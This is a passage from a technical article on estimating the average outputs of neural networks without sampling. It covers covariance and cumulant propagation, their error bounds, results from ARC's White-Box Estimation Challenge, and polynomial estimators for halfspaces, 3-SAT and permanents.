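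where the sum starts at k = 1 and mᵢ = E[g(yᵢ)]. The factors in parentheses are the Hermite coefficients of each neuron, written as derivatives of its mean output with respect to its mean input. For ReLU, the k = 1 factor is σΦ(μ/σ), so the first term of the series is

Cov(y₁, y₂) · Φ(μ₁/σ₁) · Φ(μ₂/σ₂).

This is the covariance of the two inputs multiplied by each neuron's probability of being active. For k ≥ 2 the factor is σ(−1)ᵏHe_{k−2}(μ/σ)φ(μ/σ), so further terms are easy to compute.

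The series converges quickly when the correlation is small. For two ReLU neurons with standard Gaussian inputs and a correlation of 0.1, two terms give the covariance (about 0.026) with an error below one in a million. The three-neuron network is the worst case, because the inputs x and −x have correlation −1. Its true covariance is −0.159, but one term gives −0.25, two give −0.170 and four give −0.164. Wright and colleagues measured the error at a correlation of 0.5, with standard deviations of 1 and means between −5 and 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four. An approximation that Anqi Wu and colleagues published in 2019 was off by up to 0.116 on the same test.

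Wu and colleagues note that in a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons in a layer is typically about 1/√n. A few terms of the series are therefore enough for these covariances. But a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so on the diagonal of the covariance matrix, the error from cutting the series short does not shrink with width. Their algorithm therefore uses the exact formula for variances and the shortened series for covariances between different neurons.

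### From variances to exact covariances

According to Wright and colleagues, Frey and Hinton (1999) were the first to publish the mean and variance formulas for ReLU in work on neural networks. Gast and Roth (2018) carried means and variances through modern networks but ignored the covariances between neurons. Bibi and colleagues (2018) gave an exact covariance formula for ReLU, but only for inputs with mean zero, which are rare after the first layer. Fischer and colleagues (2022) used Hermite expansions to show how means, covariances and higher-order cumulants could pass through an MLP, although Wu and colleagues note that the paper's implementation and error analysis focused on covariances.

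The 2024 series removed the restriction on the mean, and two papers from January 2026 replaced the series with exact formulas. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) gives the exact output mean and covariance of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, in terms of standard one- and two-dimensional Gaussian integrals. Kuang and Lin give exact formulas, valid for any mean and covariance, for ReLU, the step function, the sine, the Gaussian cumulative function Φ, and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU defined as z·Φ(z). They evaluate the two-dimensional integral numerically at ten points. By June 2026, *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) had adopted their GELU formula.

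These formulas also cover residual layers, which add a linear function of a layer's input to its output. Residual layers require the covariance between each neuron's output and the values that bypass it, which Kuang and Lin also compute exactly. Convolutions are linear, so they need no new formulas. The formulas do not cover softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities and is central to the attention layers in language models. Kuang and Lin describe softmax as an open problem.

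The size of the covariance matrix is a more practical limit. The first layer of the image classifier that Wright and colleagues tested has 28 × 28 × 32 = 25,088 outputs, so its full covariance matrix has about 629 million entries.

### Accuracy against sampling

Wright and colleagues compared their propagated means and variances with estimates from 75,000 sampled inputs, repeating each test 200 times. They first tested ReLU networks with random weights; the fully connected ones had 100 neurons per hidden layer. With four layers, the ratio of the sampled mean to the propagated mean was 1.000 ± 0.014 (average ± standard deviation), and the ratio for variances was 1.010 ± 0.011. With eight layers, the ratios were 1.000 ± 0.001 and 1.016 ± 0.017. The method of Bibi and colleagues was much less consistent, with a ratio for means of 0.999 ± 0.643 at four layers.

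Training could create correlations between weights that random networks lack, so they also tested a convolutional network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Across its ten outputs, the average ratio was between 0.999 and 1.001 for means and between 1.001 and 1.009 for variances. The variance ratio was above 1 in every test, which suggests that the method slightly underestimates the spread. The inputs were single images with Gaussian noise added, so the results show that the method can predict the effect of noise on a trained network, but not that it can estimate the network's average output over all images, which do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

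Kuang and Lin tested 36 random networks with more than one hidden layer, each on three input distributions. For each case, they computed the KL divergence between the propagated Gaussian and the Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance, which they estimated using samples spread more evenly than random ones. They compared the results with those of two older methods. Linearisation replaces the network with its tangent at the mean input, and the unscented transform runs the network on a small set of chosen inputs. On the distributions with the largest variance, the median KL divergence was 340 times as large for linearisation as for exact propagation, and 33 and 2,000 times as large for two versions of the unscented transform. The experiment did not compare exact propagation with sampling using equal computation, and none of the networks were large.

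Linearisation takes less computation, and it works well when the input varies little. It fails in the three-neuron network because the output is flat around x = 0, so the tangent predicts an output of exactly zero. In *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, Adams and Venturi (2026) apply linearisation to leaky ReLU networks, which multiply negative values by a small constant such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. The tangent is then exact as long as no neuron's input changes sign. They also studied networks that repeatedly take their own output as input, for example to forecast a physical system. Carrying a single Gaussian through many repetitions became unstable, so they went back to a method based on sampled points for long forecasts.

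### Error bounds for the Gaussian approximation

The covariance series is exact if a layer's inputs are Gaussian, but Wright and colleagues prove nothing about the error for non-Gaussian inputs. Their list of open problems includes developing a theory of when the Gaussian approximation applies.

Kuang and Lin prove an error bound for inputs that vary little. If the input's standard deviation is proportional to a small number s, the error of exact propagation is at most a constant times s⁴ at any fixed depth, while the error of linearisation is generally proportional to s². Halving s therefore reduces the bound for exact propagation by a factor of 16, compared with a factor of 4 for the linearisation error. Their experiment on a deep sine network shows the predicted rate. The theorem holds for any fixed weights, but the constant depends on them.

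This is still far from a certificate. The theorem describes how fast the error shrinks as s approaches zero, but it does not bound the error for inputs with a variance of 1. It also requires an activation function with four bounded derivatives, which includes GELU and the sine but excludes ReLU and the step function. The quantity being averaged must be equally smooth, which allows the network's output itself but rules out a failure indicator that jumps from 0 to 1.

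Wu and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require the input to vary only slightly, but it holds only on average over networks with random weights. For such networks with fixed depth, standard Gaussian inputs and polynomial activation functions, the mean squared error of covariance propagation shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², where n is the width. With about the same compute, sampling uses around n inputs, so its mean squared error is proportional to 1/n. They expect the result to extend to other activation functions. Their analysis also indicates that exact covariances between different neurons, like those of Kuang and Lin, would barely improve the estimate in this setting.

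For some weights, the error can be arbitrarily large. In an example from Kuang and Lin, a hidden neuron outputs 2 when a standard Gaussian input is positive and 0 otherwise, and the final neuron outputs α if the hidden value is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The true output is always 0. But a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the hidden value, both 1, is above 3 about 2.3% of the time, so the estimated mean output is about 0.023α, which grows without limit as α increases.

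The same approximation can also greatly underestimate the probability of failure. Suppose instead that the hidden neuron outputs 100 when its input is above 4.75, which happens for about one in a million inputs, and that the network fails when this output is above 50. The true failure probability is about 10⁻⁶. The neuron's output has a mean near zero and a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the threshold of 50 is roughly 500 standard deviations from the mean. Covariance propagation therefore gives a failure probability below 10^(−50,000).

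## Cumulant propagation in wide random networks

Covariance propagation keeps only a layer's means and covariances, so it misses skewness and any dependence that involves three or more neurons at once. Cumulant propagation also keeps higher-order statistics, called cumulants, up to a chosen order K. Covariance propagation is the case K = 2. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced the method in 2022 for arithmetic circuits. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published a version for MLPs and proved that, on average over random weights, it can match the accuracy of sampling with less computation if the network is wide enough.

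### Cumulants from partitions

The first-order cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second-order cumulant of two variables is their covariance. These and all the higher cumulants come from the partition formula,

E[X₁X₂···X_k] = Σ Π κ(S),

where the sum runs over every way of dividing the k variables into groups, the product runs over the groups S in that division, and κ(S) is the joint cumulant of the variables in S. There are five ways to divide three variables, so

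E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

The last term is the part of E[XYZ] that the means and covariances don't account for. In the earlier example, x and y are independent fair bits, and z is a bit that is 1 when they differ. The means are all 1/2, the covariances are all zero and E[xyz] is 0, so κ(x, y, z) is −1/8.

A variable can appear more than once in a cumulant. κ(X, X) is the variance of X, and κ(X, X, X) is the average of (X − E[X])³, which is positive when the distribution has a longer tail on the high side. For jointly Gaussian variables every cumulant above second order is zero, so the higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

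In the earlier three-neuron network, ReLU(|x| − 1), correcting for the third cumulant removes most of the Gaussian approximation's error. The approximation gave 0.153, and the true average is 0.167. The last neuron's input, |x| − 1, has a third cumulant of 0.218. To correct for it, we multiply 0.218/3! by the third derivative of the neuron's mean output with respect to its mean input. This adds 0.0126, which raises the estimate to 0.1655 and cuts the error from 8% to 0.7%.

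Adding more terms doesn't always improve the estimate. The fourth cumulant of |x| − 1 contributes −0.0073, which alone would lower the estimate to 0.158. The term with the square of the third cumulant contributes +0.0073, which happens to cancel it. A method that kept only one of these terms would be less accurate than one that stopped at the third cumulant.

### Linear layers

Cumulants are linear in each variable separately, just as covariances are. If y = Wx, then

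κ(y_i, y_j, y_k) = Σ W_ia W_jb W_kc κ(x_a, x_b, x_c),

where the sum runs over all a, b and c. The formula is exact for any distribution of x, and the same pattern holds at every order.

The difficulty is the size of the calculation. In a network of width n, the cumulants of order k form a table with n^k entries. At width 256, that is about 17 million entries for k = 3 and 4.3 billion for k = 4. Multiplying this table by the weights, one index at a time, takes on the order of n^(k+1) operations.

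High-order cumulants matter less in a wide random network, where each neuron's input is close to Gaussian. Wu and colleagues show that the average square of an order-r cumulant of these inputs generally shrinks with the width n like 1/n^(r−1). A third-order cumulant is therefore about 1/n in size, while a covariance between two different neurons is about 1/√n. The average square shrinks more slowly, like 1/n^(r−2), when every neuron in the cumulant appears an even number of times, as in κ(y₁, y₁, y₂, y₂).

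### Activations

The algorithm carries cumulants through an activation function g by expanding g in Hermite polynomials for each neuron, using that neuron's mean and variance. A joint cumulant of the outputs is then a sum over diagrams. Each output neuron is a circle containing some number of dots, and a diagram divides all the dots into groups. Each group contributes the joint cumulant of the inputs its dots represent. Each circle with k dots contributes d_k/k!, where d_k is the k-th derivative of the neuron's mean output with respect to its mean input, as in the covariance series.

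The sum includes only connected diagrams, in which the groups link all the circles. It also leaves out any diagram where a group of one or two dots lies inside a single circle, because the Hermite expansion already accounts for each neuron's mean and variance.

If the inputs are Gaussian, only groups of two dots survive, and for two neurons the sum reduces to the covariance series of Wright and colleagues. If the inputs have third cumulants, the covariance of g(y₁) and g(y₂) has extra terms. The simplest are

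½·d₂(y₁)·d₁(y₂)·κ(y₁, y₁, y₂)

and the same expression with y₁ and y₂ swapped. A nonlinear layer also produces third cumulants from Gaussian inputs. For example, κ(g(y₁), g(y₂), g(y₃)) includes the term

d₂(y₁)·d₁(y₂)·d₁(y₃)·Cov(y₁, y₂)·Cov(y₁, y₃).

The full sum has infinitely many terms for ReLU, so the algorithm truncates it. It then repeats the linear and nonlinear steps for each layer and returns the estimated means after the last layer.

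### Repeated neurons

As with the covariance series, truncating the sum works when all neurons in a cumulant are different but fails when one appears twice, because a neuron's variance does not shrink with width. For a ReLU neuron with standard Gaussian input, the first term of the covariance series gives an output variance of 0.25, but the true value is 0.341. The algorithm would make an error like this for every neuron, however wide the network.

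Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by computing power cumulants, which are joint cumulants of powers of different neurons. Suppose the algorithm needs κ(X₁, X₁, X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are two neurons' outputs. The partition formula gives

κ(X₁, X₁, X₂) = κ(X₁², X₂) − 2κ(X₁)κ(X₁, X₂).

No cumulant on the right repeats a neuron. To find κ(X₁², X₂), the algorithm expands g² in Hermite polynomials for the first neuron and g for the second, then applies the diagram sum to two different neurons. For K = 2, this is the earlier rule, which truncates the series for covariances but not for variances.

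When K is odd, the algorithm also needs some information about the cumulants of order K + 1, because those in which every neuron appears an even number of times are too large to ignore. The sum of all the cumulants with matched pairs, called the full trace, is enough. For K = 1, the full trace is the sum of the variances, and the algorithm treats every neuron as having the average variance. This is a reasonable approximation because each neuron in the next layer mixes all n neurons with random weights, so the variance of its input depends mainly on that average. For K = 3, the full trace is the sum of κ(x_i, x_i, x_j, x_j) over all i and j.

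Both corrections were essential. In networks with four hidden layers, the full algorithm's mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/n^K at large widths, as the theory predicts. When Wu and colleagues removed the corrections, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method could no longer compete with sampling. The general algorithm was already four years old, so ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits these details to the decision to judge estimators against sampling.

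### Storing cumulants in factors

With a full table of third cumulants, each layer requires on the order of n⁴ operations. For K ≥ 3, a factorised version of the algorithm stores the order-K cumulants in about n^(K−1) numbers instead of n^K, which reduces both storage and time by a factor of n without changing the estimate.

For example, the term with two covariances has n³ values, one for each choice of three neurons, but they all come from one n × n covariance matrix and a few lists of n numbers. The next linear layer can apply its weights directly to matrices built from these, using on the order of n³ operations, without building the full table of values.

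Each nonlinear layer adds new matrices that the factorised version must propagate through all later layers, so its operation count grows with the square of the depth. For a ReLU network with L hidden layers and K = 3, the largest term in the operation count is 30n³L² for the factorised version and (7/3)n⁴L for the basic one. At width 256, these terms and the next-largest ones suggest that the factorised version stops using fewer operations than the basic one somewhere between 20 and 30 hidden layers.

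Wu and colleagues also tested an augmented version that adds part of the order K + 1 table. It is more accurate but takes more computation, so it is an option between K and K + 1.

### The two theorems

The theorems concern the mean squared error of each output, averaged over random weights. They assume that:

- the number of hidden layers stays fixed while the width n grows;
- the activation functions are polynomials;
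- the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n;
- the inputs are independent standard Gaussians;
- the error tolerance ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

The first theorem is that the basic algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². Sampling takes time of the same order, because it needs about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each. The second theorem is that, when ε² is at most of order 1/n², the factorised algorithm takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n less than sampling.

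Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K, so the algorithm uses the smallest K for which 1/n^K is no larger than ε². The basic version then takes about n^(K+1) operations. If ε² is just below 1/n², K = 2 is not quite accurate enough, and K = 3 takes about n⁴ operations, the same as sampling. But K = 3 can bring the error down to order 1/n³, and sampling would need about n⁵ operations to match that. The first theorem therefore describes the least favourable tolerances, and at the most favourable ones even the basic version takes fewer operations than sampling by a factor of n.

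The factorised version with K = 3 takes about n³ operations, so its advantage ranges from a factor of n to a factor of n². The second theorem excludes larger values of ε². When ε² is between 1/n and 1/n², the algorithm needs a full covariance matrix, which already takes n³ operations to compute and has no factorised form.

These are average-case guarantees with unspecified constants. As ARC acknowledges, they don't show how well the method performs at any particular width. They also don't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial.

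### Accuracy at width 256

Wu and colleagues therefore tested the algorithm on random ReLU networks with widths up to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They took the average of about 17 billion samples as the correct answer for each network, and repeated each test with five sets of random weights. To compare methods, they divided each mean squared error by the variance of a single sample, so that sampling with N inputs scores 1/N.

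At width 256 and with the same number of operations, the factorised versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Results for GELU and tanh were similar. The tanh networks needed biases, because without them every output averages to zero by symmetry. The paper also applies the method to rare events and to training a small network.

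Sampling can do better than plain Monte Carlo, so the comparison also included quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, but cumulant propagation still had a clear advantage in the shallow networks.

The advantage in running time was much smaller. Joint cumulants don't depend on the order of the variables, so efficient code would compute each one only once. The researchers' code computes duplicates, but their operation counts exclude them. For the largest fourth-order multiplications in the basic version, the adjusted count is about 16% of the operations the code performs. The code also spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which run slowly in Python. On Nvidia B200 GPUs, the algorithms still beat sampling at 2 hidden layers, but ARC says they often lose to sampling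 on running time. Wu and colleagues expect better code to close most of the gap, particularly for wide networks, but nobody has shown this yet.

### Deep and narrow networks

Cumulant propagation becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error, in units of the variance of one run, is at most

c_K·(L/n)^K,

where c_K depends only on K. They reached this by a heuristic analysis, and in their tests at width 256 the error did grow roughly in proportion to L^K at larger depths. Sampling has no such problem, because its error in these units is 1/N at any depth.

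The formula is consistent with the results at width 256. Going from 2 to 8 hidden layers multiplies L by 4, which for K = 4 would multiply the error by 4⁴ = 256. The factorised version also needs 16 times as much compute, while a sampling run needs 4 times as much. The advantage over sampling would therefore shrink by a factor of 256 × 16/4 = 1,024, about enough to eliminate the thousandfold advantage at 2 layers.

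If depth grows in proportion to width, the ratio L/n stays constant and making the network wider doesn't reduce the bound. No one knows yet whether a method that avoids sampling can match sampling for such networks. Wu and colleagues believe there is an algorithm whose error doesn't grow with depth, but they haven't found one.

The other open case is narrow networks, where the width is fixed and the goal is an ever smaller error. Sampling can always reach it with more runs, but cumulant propagation can only raise K, which multiplies the computation by about n each time and may not help. In the narrower networks that Wu and colleagues tested, raising K sometimes made the estimate worse. Some combinations of small width and large depth gave a mean squared error more than ten times the variance of one run, so running the network on a single random input would have given a better estimate of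 the average. The theorems don't apply to this case, because they let the width grow and limit how fast ε can shrink.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC hoped others would find better methods for deep networks, so it set up a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge opened with a warm-up round at the end of May 2026, and Phase 1 followed on 18 June.

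Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every neuron over standard Gaussian inputs. Only the last layer counts towards the score. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote at the launch that it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
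|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Depth divided by width | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| New prize money | none | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In each phase, the budget is enough for about 65,000 runs of the network, counting only the matrix multiplications. The correct answers come from sampling with about 15,000 times that budget, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

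The score for each network is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, and lower is better. AIcrowd's *scoring model* counts any fraction below 10% as 10%, so that a program can't win just by using very little computation. An early version of the rules set this floor at 50%. A program that exceeds the budget gets the score for predicting zero everywhere. Doubling the number of samples halves the mean squared error and doubles the computation, so plain sampling scores about the same at any sample size between the floor and the budget. A method's score relative to plain sampling therefore shows how much more efficient it is.

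#### Phase 1

Sampling did better than weight analysis on the 32-layer networks of Phase 1. AIcrowd has not named the winners, but its *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

Several of the strongest published entries ran the network on a carefully chosen set of inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output. The average over Gaussian inputs is therefore a known constant times the average over directions, so the chosen inputs only need to cover a sphere evenly. One way to do this in 256 dimensions is the Kerdock construction, which combines up to 129 sets of perpendicular directions so that any two directions from different sets have the same angle between them, up to sign. Using all 129 sets and including the opposite of every direction gives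 66,048 inputs.

skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used a construction of this kind to score 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling. The choice of inputs does not depend on the weights at all.

There is little room to improve these fixed sets of inputs. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes a proof by a contestant called kaileh57 for networks of infinite width with 32 hidden layers. The proof shows that no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weightings can reduce the error measure by more than about 0.02% compared with the full Kerdock set. Like the theorems of Wu and colleagues, this result concerns an average over random weights. Further progress would have to come from negative weightings, from runs that take less computation, or from inputs and corrections that depend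 on the particular network.

The best score among these published examples came from combining sampling with an analytical estimate. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, reports a score of 9.09 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times better than plain sampling. The team ran each network on the Kerdock directions and corrected the sampled result with an analytical estimate of the first nine layers. The correction is a control variate, which uses the difference between the sampled and analytical values at layer 9 to help predict the sampling error at the last layer. According to jamesrahenry, it reduced the final error by 17.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.8% to 26.3%. Most of the improvement over plain sampling therefore came from better inputs and runs that took less compute. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes another combination,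 which sampled through the first 31 layers and used a corrected Gaussian formula for the last.

Estimates from the weights alone did much worse. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* also describes an entry that extends the K = 3 algorithm with a compressed approximation of the fourth cumulants. It scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, some 2.5 times worse than plain sampling. But jamesrahenry reports that on 30 test networks its error was 77% lower than that of the original algorithm's factorised version with K = 3, and 48% lower than with K = 4. The same tests give independent evidence of how error grows with depth L. It grew roughly as L^2.7 for K = 3 and L^4.1 for K = 4, close to the conjectured L³ and L⁴, and as L^2.2 for the new method.

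Errors that accumulate in the means and covariances over 32 layers seem to be much more damaging than the Gaussian approximation at a single layer. Another contestant, trim_qewas, tested this by replacing the estimated means and covariances at every layer with their true values while keeping the Gaussian formula. This would have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, better than Team Puffi's mixture, though no contestant could use the true values in a real entry.

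These comparisons are easy to misjudge. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that most of the work went into an analytical estimator, in the belief that it beat sampling, before the team found that it had misread a table of benchmark results. Switching to sampling with adjusted inputs improved the team's score by a factor of 23.

The published entries are also a selected group. The first edition of *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a contestant's scan of 1,405 graded submissions. Of these, 864 scored better than the contestant's own entry, and nearly all of those 864 had no public description. The public ranking also had two far better scores, 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, which no published technique could explain. Both disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the entries at the end of the phase.

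#### Phase 2

AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant propagation a better chance. The ratio L/n is an eighth of its Phase 1 value, so for K = 3 the conjectured bound is 8³ = 512 times smaller. The new rules also prohibit any computation that the official operation counter can't count.

Weight analysis has done far better in this setting. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, a contestant who ranked about tenth in September, published an estimator that runs no samples through the network. It scored 5.40 × 10⁻⁹, more than 200 times lower than the score of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for plain sampling. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all of the code under 504aldo's direction.

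The factorised K = 3 algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget in its original form, so 504aldo had to make it more efficient. Part of the improvement came from rearranging the matrix multiplications without changing the result. Most of the rest came from compressing the matrices that describe third-order dependence from much earlier layers. 504aldo could not discard these matrices, because leaving out even one layer's contribution roughly quadrupled the final error.

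Tracking higher-order cumulants reduced the error in successive versions. ARC's example program for covariance propagation had a mean squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Adding third cumulants reduced it by a factor of almost 90, to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. Tracking fourth cumulants in full took too much computation, so 504aldo approximated part of them as a multiple of the covariances, with one multiplier per layer. This roughly halved the error, to 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. The multipliers were fitted to eight of the public networks, and nobody has explained why this approximation works.

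It is unclear how the leading entries work. When 504aldo published the estimator, the top entry had a mean squared error of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ using 16% of the budget, for a score of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. That is more than 400 times better than plain sampling, while the best sampling-based entries described in Phase 1 were about seven times better. The leaders are therefore probably analysing the weights too, but 504aldo could not work out how they reached this accuracy with so little of the budget.

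Prizes for the best scores depend on a final run with new networks rather than on the public ranking. A separate prize goes to the best algorithm, and ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour new mechanistic ideas over sampling and finely tuned constants. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026, and a contestant on the forum says AIcrowd will announce the winners on 15 November.

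## Products of random functions: halfspaces, satisfiability and permanents

Cumulant propagation works on wide layers, where each neuron adds up many small contributions. Other averages are products of many factors, such as the probability that every neuron in a layer is active at once. ARC took on a problem of this kind first when it began judging estimators against sampling. In May 2026 it described a general method in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. Given k random objects c₁, …, c_k and a simple function F, the task is to estimate the average over x of

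F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) ··· F(c_k, x).

The estimator receives the actual c₁, …, c_k, and ARC judges it by its squared error averaged over random choices of them, so any guarantee is average-case.

### Three choices of F

A halfspace is everything on one side of a plane through the origin. For each of k halfspaces, let c_i be a vector perpendicular to its plane, with n independent standard Gaussian entries. Let x be another vector with entries drawn the same way, and let F(c_i, x) be 1 if c_i·x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The product of the F(c_i, x) is 1 only when x lies in all k halfspaces, so its average over x is the fraction of a sphere's surface that they share. This is also the probability that all k neurons of a one-layer ReLU network are active. Under the presumption of independence, the estimate is 1/2^k.

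In 3-SAT, a clause such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a true/false variable or its negation. A formula consists of k clauses that must all be true. Let F(c_i, x) be 1 if the assignment x makes clause c_i true, and 0 otherwise. The average of the product of these values over all 2ⁿ assignments is then the fraction that solve the formula, and multiplying it by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions. A clause with three different variables is false for an eighth of the assignments, so presuming that the clauses are independent gives an estimate of (7/8)^k for this fraction.

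For the permanent, c_i is row i of an n × n matrix of random 0s and 1s, and x is a random permutation, which assigns a different column to each row. F(c_i, x) is row i's entry in its assigned column. With k = n, multiplying the average by n! gives the permanent, which here counts the ways to choose n ones with no two in the same row or column. For the matrix with rows 110, 011 and 101, two of the six permutations give only ones, so the average is 1/3. Treating the rows as independent gives (2/3)³, or about 0.30, because two rows can then be assigned the same column.

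### Multiplying in one halfspace at a time

ARC's method is a deduction–projection estimator. It multiplies the factors into a running product one at a time, computing each multiplication exactly and then simplifying the result. For halfspaces, it simplifies the product to the polynomial in x of degree at most d with the smallest mean squared error. The estimate is the exact average of the final polynomial.

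With two halfspaces we can check this against an exact answer. Only the part of x in the plane of the two normals matters, and its direction is uniform on a circle. Each halfspace covers half the circle. If the angle between the normals is θ, the two halves overlap in an arc of angle π − θ, so the probability that x lies in both is

(π − θ)/(2π).

At 60° this is 1/3. The independent guess of 1/4 is correct only when the normals are perpendicular.

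Now take d = 1. Scale the normals to length 1, and let z₁ and z₂ be their dot products with x. These are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ = cos θ. The best degree-1 approximation to the first factor is 1/2 + z₁/√(2π). Multiplying this by the second factor and averaging gives

1/4 + ρ/(2π),

which is 0.3296 at 60°, or 1.1% too low. Degree 2 changes nothing, and degree 3 adds ρ³/(12π), which reduces the error to 0.13%.

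Random normals in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical correlation of about 1/√n. For n = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the independent guess is 6% too low and the degree-1 estimate is 0.01% too low. Sampling would need about 275 million draws of x to be as accurate as the degree-1 estimate.

With a third halfspace, the estimator has to simplify the product of the first two before it continues. At degree 1 that product becomes

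1/4 + ρ₁₂/(2π) + (z₁ + z₂)/(2√(2π)),

where ρ₁₂ is the correlation between z₁ and z₂. Multiplying by the third factor and averaging gives 1/8 + (ρ₁₂ + ρ₁₃ + ρ₂₃)/(4π). The exact answer has arcsin ρ in place of each ρ. If all three normals are 60° apart, the exact probability is 1/4, the estimate is 0.244 and the independent guess is 0.125.

### Choosing what to keep

To see why low-degree polynomials are the right thing to keep, let g(x) be the running product and f(x) the product of the remaining factors. The goal is to estimate the average of f(x)g(x). The estimator can't write f out in full, but the distribution of the remaining factors is known, so it can replace g with a simpler function g̃ chosen so that the averages of f·g̃ and f·g are close for a typical random f. ARC calls this mechanistic L² sketching, where L² refers to measuring a function by its average square.

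The solution uses a kernel,

K(x, x′) = E_f[f(x)·f(x′)],

which is like a matrix with one row and one column for every possible input. Diagonalising it gives a set of eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue. If we scale an eigenfunction φ so that its average square is 1, its eigenvalue is the average, over random f, of the square of E_x[f(x)φ(x)]. Components with small eigenvalues therefore have little effect on the final answer for most f, and the estimator discards them. The errors from different eigenfunctions are uncorrelated, so their squares add. The mean squared error of one simplification is then at most the largest discarded eigenvalue times the average square of g.

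For halfspaces, the angle formula also gives the kernel. A random normal has a nonnegative dot product with both x and x′ with probability (π − θ)/(2π), where θ is now the angle between x and x′. With m factors left, the kernel is this probability to the power m. Rotating x and x′ together doesn't change the kernel, so its eigenfunctions on the sphere are polynomials, and those of the same degree share an eigenvalue. With one factor left and n = 100, the eigenvalue is 0.25 for the constant, about 0.0016 for each of the 100 linear components, zero for the quadratic ones and about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for each of the roughly 172,000 cubic ones.

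There are so many high-degree components that each has a small eigenvalue. The eigenvalues sum to the average square of f, which is at most 1. Roughly n^(d+1)/(d+1)! components of degree d + 1 share the same eigenvalue, so that eigenvalue is at most about (d+1)!/n^(d+1). To compete with 1/ε² samples, the Alignment Research Center sets d to the largest integer with n^d ≤ 1/ε². The discarded eigenvalues are then below ε², ignoring the factorial. For n = 100 and a million samples, d is 3.

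Ordinary regression would find the best polynomial, but it would be too slow, because it involves a matrix with about 1/ε² rows and columns and so takes time of order 1/ε⁴ for each factor. Using Hermite polynomials reduces the total time to order k(log 1/ε)²/ε², compared with kn/ε² for sampling. Ignoring constants, the method becomes slower than sampling when 1/ε exceeds 2^√n. Sampling would need about a million samples to reach that accuracy for n = 100, and about 10⁶⁰ for n = 10,000.

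### Clauses and permutations

The same approach works for random 3-SAT. If we write true as 1 and false as −1, the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" equals

7/8 + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/8 − (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/8 + x₁x₂x₃/8.

A random literal is equally likely to be a variable or its negation, so swapping true and false for any one variable leaves the distribution of formulas unchanged. This symmetry makes the products of distinct variables, such as x₁x₂, the eigenfunctions of the kernel.

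Suppose the second clause is "not x₁ or x₄ or x₅". The two clauses share only the constant term, which is 7/8 in both, and the x₁ term, whose coefficients are 1/8 and −1/8. The average of their product is therefore (7/8)² − (1/8)² = 3/4, while assuming the clauses are independent gives 0.766. The value 3/4 is exact because the first clause can fail only when x₁ is false and the second only when x₁ is true, so they never fail together.

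One ARC framework covers both halfspaces and 3-SAT. It uses Gelfand pairs, a concept from group theory that describes symmetries strong enough to determine the eigenfunctions by themselves. ARC's second method for 3-SAT simulates random walks and takes advantage of each clause having only eight nonzero coefficients. It works for coefficients of any size, provided their signs are random.

The permanent of a random 0/1 matrix doesn't quite fit the framework. If two permutations agree on *a* of the *m* remaining rows, the kernel is 2^a/4^m. The remaining rows enter the kernel differently from those the estimator has already multiplied in, so there is less symmetry to use.

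### Results against sampling

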